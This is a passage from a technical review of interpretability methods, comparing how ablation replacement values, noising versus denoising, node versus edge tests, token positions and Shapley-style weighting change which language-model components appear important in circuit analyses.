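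The researcher blames zero ablation because no head outputs exactly zero during training, so zeroing one may put the rest of the model in a state that didn't occur in training. That may be right, but the way the score is calculated could also produce much of the same pattern. Suppose the feature is the sum of the heads' contributions and averages 10 over the sequences, with head 3 supplying 6 of that on average. Zeroing the head lowers the average to 4, a cut of 60%. Fixing the head at its own average raises the feature on some sequences and lowers it on others, but the feature's average stays at 10. If the score is the change in that average, mean ablation gives every head a score of zero, however much it contributes.

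If this explanation is right, the mean-ablation column can't rule out that head 3 helps drive the feature. Every sequence contains a repetition, so the mean preserves a constant "repetition" signal, much as the IOI mean does for names. Ablating with a mean taken over sequences without repetitions would be a better test.

This account is also a conjecture. It assumes that the researcher computed the mean at the token where the feature fires. The published code inserts a single vector per head at every token position, and if that vector is an average over all positions, the signal is diluted. The account also has difficulty with the feature for repeated phrasing, which fell under mean ablation. Simple addition would not produce that fall if the mean came from the token where the feature fires.

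### Constant and varying contributions

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) uses the disagreement between replacement values as a measurement. Its method, Interchange-Sobol, disables the same part of a model in two ways, by zeroing the part's output and by replacing it with the output from another prompt, called the donor. The parts are whole attention and MLP blocks (24 in GPT-2 small), and the intervention affects only the last token of the prompt. The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar to the original in logit difference and in how strongly each layer contributes to the answer.

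Let $Y$ be the intact model's logit difference on a prompt, and let $Y_{\text{swap},g}$ and $Y_{\text{zero},g}$ be its values after each intervention on block $g$. The two indices are

$$ST_{\text{swap}}(g)=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-Y_{\text{swap},g})^2\bigr]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad ST_{\text{zero}}(g)=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-Y_{\text{zero},g})^2\bigr]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Both indices are average squared changes divided by the same denominator, so they are on the same scale. In the idealised case an index cannot exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues exclude any block that scores higher, reasoning that the replacement may have pushed the model outside its normal range.

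The method then takes the difference, $\delta(g)=ST_{\text{swap}}(g)-ST_{\text{zero}}(g)$. A positive value means that the wrong content does more damage than no content, which Guo and colleagues read as a sign that the block carries prompt-specific information. A negative value means that no content does more damage, which suggests that the block supplies something the rest of the computation needs for any prompt.

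Their justification is close to the arithmetic of heads P and Q. Suppose the output responds almost linearly to the block, and the block writes a constant plus some content that varies from prompt to prompt. Let $C$ be the variance of the content's effect on $Y$, and $N$ the square of the constant's effect. Under further assumptions about how donors match prompts, and apart from small error terms,

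$$ST_{\text{swap}}\approx\frac{C}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad ST_{\text{zero}}\approx\frac{C+N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \delta\approx\frac{C-N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Swapping leaves the constant part of a head's output in place because the donor has it too, whereas zeroing removes it. Head P, whose output is large and nearly constant, would get a negative $\delta$, and head Q would get a positive one.

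For factual recall, Guo and colleagues used 500 pairs of prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". GPT-2 small's first MLP block ranked first among the 24 blocks under swapping, zeroing and mean ablation. They also tried other donors on this block and on the attention block in layer 9 (counting from 0), which ranked second under swapping. The zero-ablation figures below are derived from the contrasts they report. The rows come from slightly different runs.

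| Replacement | First MLP block | Layer-9 attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 | about 9 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.027 | 3.8 |
| Similar prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 | 4.1 |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 | 4.2 |
| IOI prompt | 0.196 | 0.083 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.101 | 0.033 | 3.1 |

The MLP block stays ahead in every row, but its lead ranges from just over twofold to about ninefold. As with other paired prompts, the result depends on what the donor shares with the original prompt. The lead nearly disappeared when the donor asked about the same relation for a different subject, with scores of 0.081 for the MLP block and 0.067 for the attention block. When the donor asked about a different relation for the same subject, such as citizenship instead of occupation, the scores were 0.172 and 0.014. Guo and colleagues conclude that the MLP block mainly carries the relation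 and the attention block mainly carries the subject.

The sizes of the effects do not fit the linear theory. In that theory, the swap index can be at most twice the zero index, a limit it reaches when $N$ is zero. The ratio is 2.31 for GPT-2's first MLP block, which sampling error might explain, but 5.37 for the corresponding block in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mean ablation also moved the output more than zero ablation did at both GPT-2 blocks in the table. The theory predicts that this should never happen, because mean ablation leaves the constant in place, and Guo and colleagues describe mean ablation as the gentler procedure. A block's average output therefore cannot be the only reason the replacement values disagree.

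The roles also change with the task. On IOI, $\delta$ was +0.446 for the layer-9 attention block and −0.122 for the first MLP block. In Li and Janson's terms, any difference in damage between a random-donor replacement and a zero replacement is spoofing. The two readings are compatible, since a wrong activation can disrupt later layers in this way only if they use that block's output as information about the prompt.

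### One replacement value, two rankings

A difference in ranking that has another cause can easily be mistaken for an effect of the replacement value. In *Beyond Importance*, the squared index puts the first MLP block at the top under zero ablation, but a separate baseline that also uses zero ablation ranks it only ninth of 24. Guo and colleagues present that low rank as evidence that deletion underrates the block.

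The most likely reason for the gap is that the two scores average differently over prompts. The paper's zero-ablation ranking in a later pruning test uses the mean drop in logit difference, so a rise on one prompt cancels a fall on another. If removing a block raises the logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest, the mean drop is 0 but the mean squared change is 9. If the baseline also used the mean drop, the replacement value did not cause the block's fall from first place to ninth.

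In the pruning test, Guo and colleagues kept only the top-ranked blocks and zeroed the rest at the last token. The model had 70.0% accuracy with the top two blocks from the swap ranking and 57.4% with the top two from the zero ranking, compared with 91.2% when intact. With four blocks the zero ranking did better, at 78.0% against 75.4%, and with eight the two were practically equal. The swap ranking uses squared changes and the zero ranking uses mean drops, so here too, even the clear difference at two blocks can't be attributed to the replacement value alone.

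### Whole circuits under two replacement values

The broadest evidence of agreement comes from Li and Subramani, who used zero ablation in their main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation to check their conclusions. They fixed their circuits in advance. For each example, they selected the top 10% of components by EAP-IG or RelP score, and a task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then disabled the whole circuit at once.

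Testing every circuit on every task, with six tasks and five models, gives 180 accuracy drops for each scoring method. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the Pearson correlation between the drops under zero ablation and those under mean ablation was 0.97 for both scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP.

They also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and make-up, and expressed the extra accuracy lost as a share of the model's intact accuracy. For EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks, this share averaged 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. It changed most for the RelP neuron circuits of two Llama models, falling from 0.48 with zeros to 0.39 with means in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version.

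These results concern the total effect of a fixed circuit, not the ranking of single components. Two replacement values could rank a circuit's components quite differently and still have the same total effect when all of them are replaced. A Pearson correlation is also unaffected by a shift that is equal in every case. For EAP-IG neuron circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy more than removing other tasks' circuits did, by 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation. In Llama-3.2-3B, this gap rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. The five models kept the same order on this measure.

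The two procedures may have agreed partly because the removals were so severe. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% of components for an average example included 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at many tasks whatever values replace them. Li and Subramani did not test this possibility.

An even more severe removal produced the opposite result. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a small set of added weights so that a model can perform a behaviour through fewer edges (connections between components). The training uses counterfactual ablation for every removed edge.

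For one of the four behaviours, the model must supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. It is correct if it ranks the right name above the others in the function's definition. Senthil Kumar reports how three circuits for this task performed when mean activations replaced the counterfactual ones. The results are as follows, assuming the sizes quoted for the circuits are numbers of edges kept.

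| Model | Edges kept | Edges removed | Share kept | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 3,473 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 19,817 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 8,481 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

Under counterfactual ablation, the final circuits for this task in the same three models had accuracies of 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00. The comparison is only approximate because those circuits had different sizes (typically 3, 697 and 519 edges). In the Gemma model, however, the 64-edge circuit is the larger one, and the difference in size can explain little of a fall to zero. Random guessing among four names would score about 0.25, so a score of 0.00 means that the circuit consistently preferred a wrong name, although accuracy does not measure how strongly.

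Senthil Kumar found that circuits taken from the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they removed a comparable share of the edges. The extra training, which had adapted the added weights to counterfactual activations, therefore does not seem to explain the failures. Circuits from the unmodified models that withstood other replacement values generally kept most of the model's edges.

### Which explanations fit the cases?

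The distance between a component's mean and zero can change a ranking, as it does in the two-head model. It is unknown whether it did so in Gemma-2-2B, but the researcher could find out by measuring head 3's average contribution to the feature. In GPT-2 small, this distance does not explain the greater damage from mean ablation, so something nonlinear must also be involved there.

These cases don't support the idea that replacement values matter for single components but average out over sets. When a single head was removed, changing the replacement value reversed the result for one Gemma feature, but the results for another agreed. When single blocks were removed, GPT-2's top block stayed the same. Among the sets, Li and Subramani's circuits gave similar results with both replacement values, while two of Senthil Kumar's failed completely.

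The amount removed is a more promising explanation. Senthil Kumar suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement value as more edges are removed, but does not test this directly. If the amount removed matters in the three Python circuits, the share of edges matters more than the number, because the Gemma circuit failed with fewer than half as many edges removed as the Llama circuit that survived. The three circuits also come from different models, so any other difference between the models could be responsible.

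Li and Subramani's neuron circuits offer some support for the idea that larger removals are more sensitive to the replacement value. When a neuron had to recur in 75% of examples instead of 50%, the circuits shrank by a factor of five to ten, and the correlation between zero and mean ablation rose from 0.86 to 0.98 for EAP-IG and from 0.80 to 0.97 for RelP. But the stricter rule also changes which neurons remain, and when most removals do little damage, a few large accuracy drops can dominate a Pearson correlation. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks showed no similar rise. The idea is therefore still a conjecture, and the Gemma feature shows that the replacement value can matter even when the removal is small.

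A coarse metric such as accuracy could make two replacement values look either more alike or more different. Accuracy stays the same as long as the right answer remains ahead, but it drops to zero if a small change puts the right answer narrowly behind on every prompt. Both circuit studies measured accuracy and reached opposite results, so coarseness alone does not predict which way a comparison will go. To isolate its effect, a researcher would have to score the same removals with both accuracy and logit difference.

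## How do the site and direction of the intervention change the result?

Two researchers can agree on a replacement value and still run different experiments. One may replace everything a head sends out, while the other replaces only what it sends to a single later head. One may start from a normal run and damage it, while the other starts from a damaged run and repairs it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define a removal procedure:

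| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole layers, heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges or paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled activation or noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A node is a whole head or MLP block, and replacing its output changes the input to every later component. An edge connects one component to one later component. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace the earlier component's output only in the later component's input. A path is a complete route from the model's input to its output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left paths out of their experiments.

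In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made the same six choices of procedure. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their IOI circuit by replacing whole heads with means at specified token positions. ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through a model's edges one by one and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. It uses resampled activations at all positions.

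Direction and set combine into four different tests of a circuit:

| Starting run | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | Performance collapses |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Performance returns |
| Clean | Corrupt everything else | Performance survives |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | Performance stays poor |

Researchers have measured faithfulness both by restoring the circuit and by corrupting everything else, but the two tests are not equivalent. Restored activations can influence the output through connections that are not part of the circuit. Corrupting everything else blocks those connections, so it is the stricter test of whether the circuit works alone.

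### What happened to the 87%

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI. They kept the circuit's heads at the specified positions and replaced the other head outputs with means. They computed these means from prompts with three unrelated names, using about seven prompts for each sentence template. Miller and colleagues varied the parts of this procedure.

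| Change to the procedure | Effect on the recovered logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower (statistically significant for nodes but not for edges) |
| Ablate at every position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Test only prompts in which the answer is the second name, not the first | Higher |
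| Average over more prompts to compute the means | Higher with each increase |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The edge result is the most awkward, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it with nodes. Keeping a node keeps all its connections to the rest of the circuit, including some that the published circuit omits. When Miller and colleagues removed these extra connections, the logit difference rose, so the connections seem to have reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

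A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, which doesn't make it an especially good circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that some heads consistently lower performance on a task, so a circuit that omits all of them can appear to recover the model's full performance with only half of the helpful components. Miller and colleagues think that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

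The effect of the averaging set probably comes from traces of names left in the mean. When the mean is taken over only a few prompts, these traces can push the model towards one of the names in those prompts, whereas averaging over many prompts blurs the names together.

The average also hides large differences between prompts. With the procedure held fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on most individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

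Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, though not always in the same direction. In a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation, following the circuit's specified positions lowered its score, whereas in IOI it had raised the score. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. With resampled activations, it never gave the right answer. Each replacement came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so the activations outside the circuit pushed the output towards a wrong answer. Replacing the whole model's activations with means left accuracy at about 33%, the level of random guessing. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit, so the zero accuracy does not refute their claim.

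### Average first or divide first?

Two prompts are enough to show that the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 1.5.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit alone | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Share recovered | 75% | 300% | 187.5% |

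Wang and colleagues averaged over the prompts before dividing. Here that gives 2.25 / 2.25, or 100%, although the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives 187.5%.

If $m_k$ is the intact model's logit difference on prompt $k$ and $f_k$ is the circuit's, then

$$\frac{\sum_k f_k}{\sum_k m_k}=\sum_k \frac{m_k}{\sum_j m_j}\cdot\frac{f_k}{m_k}$$

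Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives an average of the per-prompt shares, weighted by the model's own logit difference on each prompt. Dividing first weights all prompts equally, which gives great influence to prompts on which the model barely prefers either name. If the intact model's difference on prompt 2 were 0.01, the circuit's difference of 1.5 would count as 15,000%. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on 0.7% of IOI prompts, so its logit difference is likely to be close to zero on some prompts, which may explain the extreme scores.

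The ranking of single components can also depend on whether the researcher averages over prompts before or after dividing by the model's logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on prompt 1 and 0.5 on prompt 2. Removing head X lowers it by 1 on prompt 1 and has no effect on prompt 2, while removing head Y has no effect on prompt 1 and lowers it by 0.4 on prompt 2. If the researcher averages first, X accounts for 22% of the logit difference and Y for 9%. If the researcher divides first, X accounts for 12.5% and Y for 40%.

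### Nodes, edges and later layers

Testing nodes instead of edges can also make a circuit look better than it is. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) studied induction (continuing a repeated sequence) in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran ACDC under five conditions that differed in how common the tokens were, and treated the edges found in all five conditions as a shared core.

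Accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models with only the core's own edges intact, and from 0.51 to 0.99 with every outgoing edge of the core's components intact. The gain was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

These gains apply to a deliberately incomplete core. In the largest model, the full ACDC circuits already reached an accuracy of about 0.88 with only their own edges, so the extra edges could have added little. In the core, the extra edges seem to have supplied connections that the task requires, but in the IOI circuit, extra edges lowered the score. The gap between node and edge tests can therefore be positive or negative, so subtracting a standard amount from a published node score would not reliably correct it.

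Cutting off indirect effects can change a ranking of single heads too. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranks 1,600 heads by their estimated effect on a model's output, once with the effects that pass through later layers cut off and once with them included, on the same 50 texts. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 and shared 30 of their top 40 heads, but only 5 of their top 8. Two heads from layer 27 entered the top 8 when indirect effects were included, because they influence the answer through later layers. Estimation error probably doesn't explain the difference, since with indirect effects included, the quick estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking refined using exact effects.

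A head that writes the answer directly has a large direct effect, while a head that supplies information to that head may have only an indirect effect. Excluding effects that pass through later components helps show where the answer enters the residual stream, but those effects need to be included when the scores are used to decide which heads to delete.

### Token positions

A head can do different things at different positions in the prompt, but many automated methods give it a single score across all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this distorts a ranking. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, the sum is 5 and the edge looks unimportant. An edge that scores 10 at each of fifteen positions totals 150 and outranks an edge that scores 100 at a single position.

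They measured both distortions in GPT-2 small on IOI, using fast gradient estimates of each edge's effect. To detect cancellation, they compared a ranking that added signed scores across positions with one that added absolute values. Among the top 1% of edges, the rank correlation was 0.760, and 17.1% of the edges in one list were missing from the other. As a control, they used the same method on different subsets of the data, and those rankings had a correlation of 0.985 and a difference of 3.9%. Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

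The second distortion was about as large. Haklay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.772 between the sum of absolute scores and the largest absolute score at any one position, compared with 0.984 in the control. Both distortions shrank when they included more edges, so ignoring positions affected the highest-ranked edges most.

Swapping activations at all positions instead of one can reverse an effect. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tests whether models that take audio input use a speaker's intonation. Swapping one late layer's activations at the answer position shifted the output in the expected direction, but doing so at every position sometimes shifted it the opposite way. The single-position result is easier to interpret because a swap at every position replaces many activations unrelated to the final decision.

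### A model with a known circuit

In a trained model, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell which procedure is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One of their two compiled models takes a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

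Zero ablation and resampling give different results for a single edge, which runs from the model's input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the positional information from this edge, and that information is the same in every string. Resampling replaces the edge's activation with one from another string, so the output doesn't change. Zero ablation deletes the positional information and breaks the program. The correct circuit therefore includes this edge under zero ablation and excludes it under resampling, although the weights, the program and the inputs are identical.

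Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC and two other discovery methods on this model, using the zero-ablation circuit as the reference. All three methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered the reference circuit. Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the resampling circuit instead, and all three recovered it perfectly, as they did for the second compiled model, which reverses a sequence.

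Miller and colleagues had also switched two of the methods from nodes to edges, so the improvement in those two can't all be attributed to the new reference circuit. ACDC already worked with edges, so its result is clearer evidence of the reference circuit's effect. Compiled models are also tiny, and a trained model may have few edges that transmit only constant information. But one such edge is enough to show that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a correct circuit.

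Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. The zero-ablation circuit is the right one if the task includes working out token positions; otherwise, the resampling circuit is right. They draw the same distinction for IOI, where zero ablation requires the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, while ablating with a mean over IOI-like prompts does not.

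Some procedures are still better than others. In their view, a claim about edges should be tested by ablating edges, and a claim about particular positions should be tested at those positions. By that standard, the node test behind the 87% was the wrong test of the published circuit. They see no general rule for choosing the replacement value, and they ask researchers to state exactly what they did and which task they expect the circuit to perform.

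### Noising and denoising

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. In *noising*, activations from a corrupted prompt are copied into a run on the clean prompt to see what breaks, which shows whether a component is necessary. *Denoising* is the reverse, and seeing what recovers shows whether a component is sufficient. The counterfactual ablations described earlier are examples of noising.

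Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose that components A and B form an AND gate, so the model needs clean activations from both. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so the researcher finds both. Denoising only one does not restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted.

If C and D form an OR gate, a clean activation from either is enough to produce the behaviour. Noising only one has no effect because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Noising one component at a time therefore misses both inputs of an OR gate, just as denoising one at a time misses both inputs of an AND gate.

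Here is an invented model that combines them. Its output gains 2 points if A and B are both clean, 3 points if C or D is clean, and 1 point if a fifth component, E, is clean. The clean run scores 6 and the corrupted run scores 0.

| Component | Fall from 6 under noising | Rise from 0 under denoising |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

The two directions rank the components in opposite orders, even though the model and both prompts are the same. Only E, which simply adds to the output, has the same score in both. For two components that share a gate and do not feed into each other, the gap between A's two scores is

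$$\bigl[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(\{A\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the gate's output when only the listed components are clean. The gap is +2 for the AND gate and −3 for the OR gate. It measures the interaction between the components and would be zero if their effects simply added up.

Denoising also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier components. A successful denoising experiment may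 therefore have found only one cross-section of a circuit.

Real circuits seem to contain both AND and OR gates. The backup heads in the IOI circuit resemble an OR gate, since they take over when the regular heads fail. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small using both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both. On IOI, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions.

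To check the labels, the team removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, but this result is close to circular because the team had labelled edges OR partly for being absent from the noising circuit. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ordinary additive edges will appear only there and be labelled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore used circuits with similar numbers of edges, but an edge close to the cut-off could still appear in only one of them by chance.

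Chen and colleagues' analysis also explains why some methods return a different circuit on each run. When a method such as ACDC noises edges one at a time, noising the first edge of an OR gate has no effect, so the method removes it. The other edge is then essential, and the method keeps it. Which edge survives depends only on the order of testing. When Chen and colleagues searched in both directions at once, circuits from different random seeds were more similar. With 1,000 edges on IOI, pairs of ACDC circuits differed by about 22 fewer edges on average. Removing the combined circuits also damaged the model more, which suggests that they contained more of the relevant components. However, they were no more faithful than circuits from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better.

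The top-ranked component can stay the same when the direction of the intervention changes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies both noising and denoising to Qwen3-4B as it chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The attention block in layer 24 had the largest effect in both directions. But this block and the one in layer 21 had much larger effects under noising (0.5 to 0.6) than under denoising. The paper attributes the gap to redundancy, which is hard to reconcile with the gate analysis, because redundant components form an OR gate and should score higher under *denoising*. The pattern in Qwen looks more like an AND gate, in which several components must all be intact.

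Comparisons become harder to interpret when the direction and the replacement value change together. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares deleting a component with copying in its activation from another prompt. Let $\alpha_i$ be the component's activation on the current prompt, $\delta_i$ its activation on the other prompt minus $\alpha_i$, and $\beta_i$ the strength of its effect on the output. Deletion depends on $\beta_i\alpha_i$ and copying on $\beta_i\delta_i$, and either can be large when the other is small. A component with an activation of 0.1 on the current prompt and 3 on the other will look irrelevant in a deletion test and powerful in a copying test. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For one of its heads, removal did the most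 damage at a different layer from the one where restoration helped most.

### What the corrupted prompt tests

Like counterfactual ablation, patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variants of one IOI prompt. The following table lists the three names in order of appearance.

| Names in the prompt | Answer | Place of the answer among the first two names | Does a name repeat? |
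|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (clean) | Mary | Second | Yes |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Second | Yes |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | First | Yes |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | None | No |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | None | No |

Suppose the model has three heads. One signals which name is the answer, another signals whether the answer came first or second, and the third signals only that some name has repeated. If the corrupted prompt is "Mary, John, Mary", patching changes only the first head's output, and the other two score zero. With "John, Mary, Mary", the second head can also get a nonzero score. The third head scores zero with both prompts, however much the model relies on it, because both contain a repeated name. It can get a nonzero score only when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, as in "John, Mary, Alice".

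Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with narrow changes, which help show what information each component handles. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend changing everything the circuit is supposed to depend on, such as all three names. A narrow change would make that test too easy, as Gao and colleagues found with prompts that shared a variable name.

Published IOI experiments differ in which names they replace. Miller and colleagues replaced all three, whereas Chen and colleagues' example replaces only the third, leaving "Mary" and "John" in place. A component that only records the first two names would have the same activation on both prompts in Chen and colleagues' example and would score zero, but it could score highly with Miller and colleagues' prompts.

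## Which other components should be absent when one is scored?

Noising scores a component when all the others start out clean, and denoising scores it when they all start out corrupted. A component can also be scored with some of the others present and the rest absent. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, there are $2^{143}$ combinations of present and absent heads among the other 143, so a researcher who wants one score per head must decide how much weight to give each combination.

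### The weights

In the formula for an importance score, the weight $w(S)$ determines how much the coalition $S$ counts when component $i$ joins it. Let $n$ be the number of components and $s$ the number in $S$.

| Rule | Weight $w(S)$ |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $S$ contains every component except $i$, otherwise 0 |
| First-in | 1 if $S$ is empty, otherwise 0 |
| Shapley | $\dfrac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$ |
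| Banzhaf | $\dfrac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$ |
| Any semivalue | $w_s$, which depends only on $s$, with $\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}w_s=1$ |

First-in scoring compares the component alone with no components. Shapley scoring adds components one at a time and averages the change from adding $i$ over all possible orders. Each coalition size then has a total weight of $1/n$. Banzhaf scoring includes each other component independently with probability $1/2$, so all coalitions are equally likely. Most coalitions are of medium size, so most of the weight falls on those sizes. For a head in GPT-2 small, about 95% of the weight falls on coalitions with between 60 and 83 of the other 143 heads.

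Two further rules, the Owen value and the Myerson value, use structure that the researcher supplies. The Owen value applies Shapley averaging twice, first between predefined groups of components and then within each group. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of a game in which components can cooperate only if a given graph connects them. Lu and colleagues apply both to teams of agents.

### How each rule divides an interaction

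Leave-one-out and Shapley values can differ only if components interact. If effects simply add up, a component adds the same amount to every coalition, so the weights make no difference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim that leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values unless the component has no effect in smaller coalitions. They split the Shapley value into $1/n$ of the leave-one-out effect plus a contribution from smaller coalitions, and note that this contribution is almost never zero. But the two values can still be equal, because the contribution can supply exactly the rest of the leave-one-out effect, as it does whenever effects are additive.

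The interaction among the components in a set $T$ is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups:

$$I(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}I(T)$$

For two components, $I(T)$ is the gap between the noising and denoising scores in the gate examples. By the second equation, an interaction among $k$ components counts only when all $k$ are present, so component $i$ adds it only to coalitions that already contain the other $k-1$. The share of the interaction credited to $i$ is the total weight of those coalitions.

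- Under leave-one-out, the others are always present, so every member receives the whole interaction.
- Under Shapley, $i$ must be the last of the $k$ to arrive, which happens in $1/k$ of the orders.
- Under Banzhaf, $k-1$ coins must all land the right way, so the share is $1/2^{k-1}$.
- Under first-in, nobody else is present, so the share is zero unless $k=1$.

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) proves the Shapley and Banzhaf results and shows that the same shares apply to an effect that appears when *any* one of $k$ components is present. For such an effect, the leave-one-out and first-in shares are swapped. Leave-one-out gives each component nothing, because another component still supplies the effect, and first-in gives each component all of it.

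Only the Shapley shares of an interaction always add up to the whole interaction. Leave-one-out counts an interaction among four components four times. The Banzhaf shares add up to the full amount for an interaction between two components, three-quarters of it for three and half of it for four.

### An example with four components

Suppose any one of components A, B and D supplies 12 units of performance, and having two or three of them adds nothing more. C independently adds 3.5, so the intact system scores 15.5.

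| Component | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | First-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and D, each | 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Place of C | First | Last | First | Last |

A's score depends on how much of its interactions each method counts. A alone has an effect of 12, each pair among A, B and D has an interaction of −12, and the three together have an interaction of +12. Leave-one-out counts A's interactions in full, which gives 12 − 12 − 12 + 12 = 0. Shapley counts half of each pair interaction and a third of the triple, or 12 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 4. Banzhaf also counts half of each pair but a quarter of the triple, or 12 − 6 − 6 + 3 = 3. First-in counts no interactions, so A scores 12.

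Shapley and Banzhaf rank different components first here, although they are often treated as near-equivalents. An engineer who can delete only one component should use the leave-one-out column, since deleting A doesn't reduce performance and deleting C reduces it by 3.5. The same column is a poor guide to deleting several components, because it also gives B and D scores of zero, yet deleting A, B and D together reduces performance by 12. Someone who can keep only one component should keep A, B or D, according to the first-in column.

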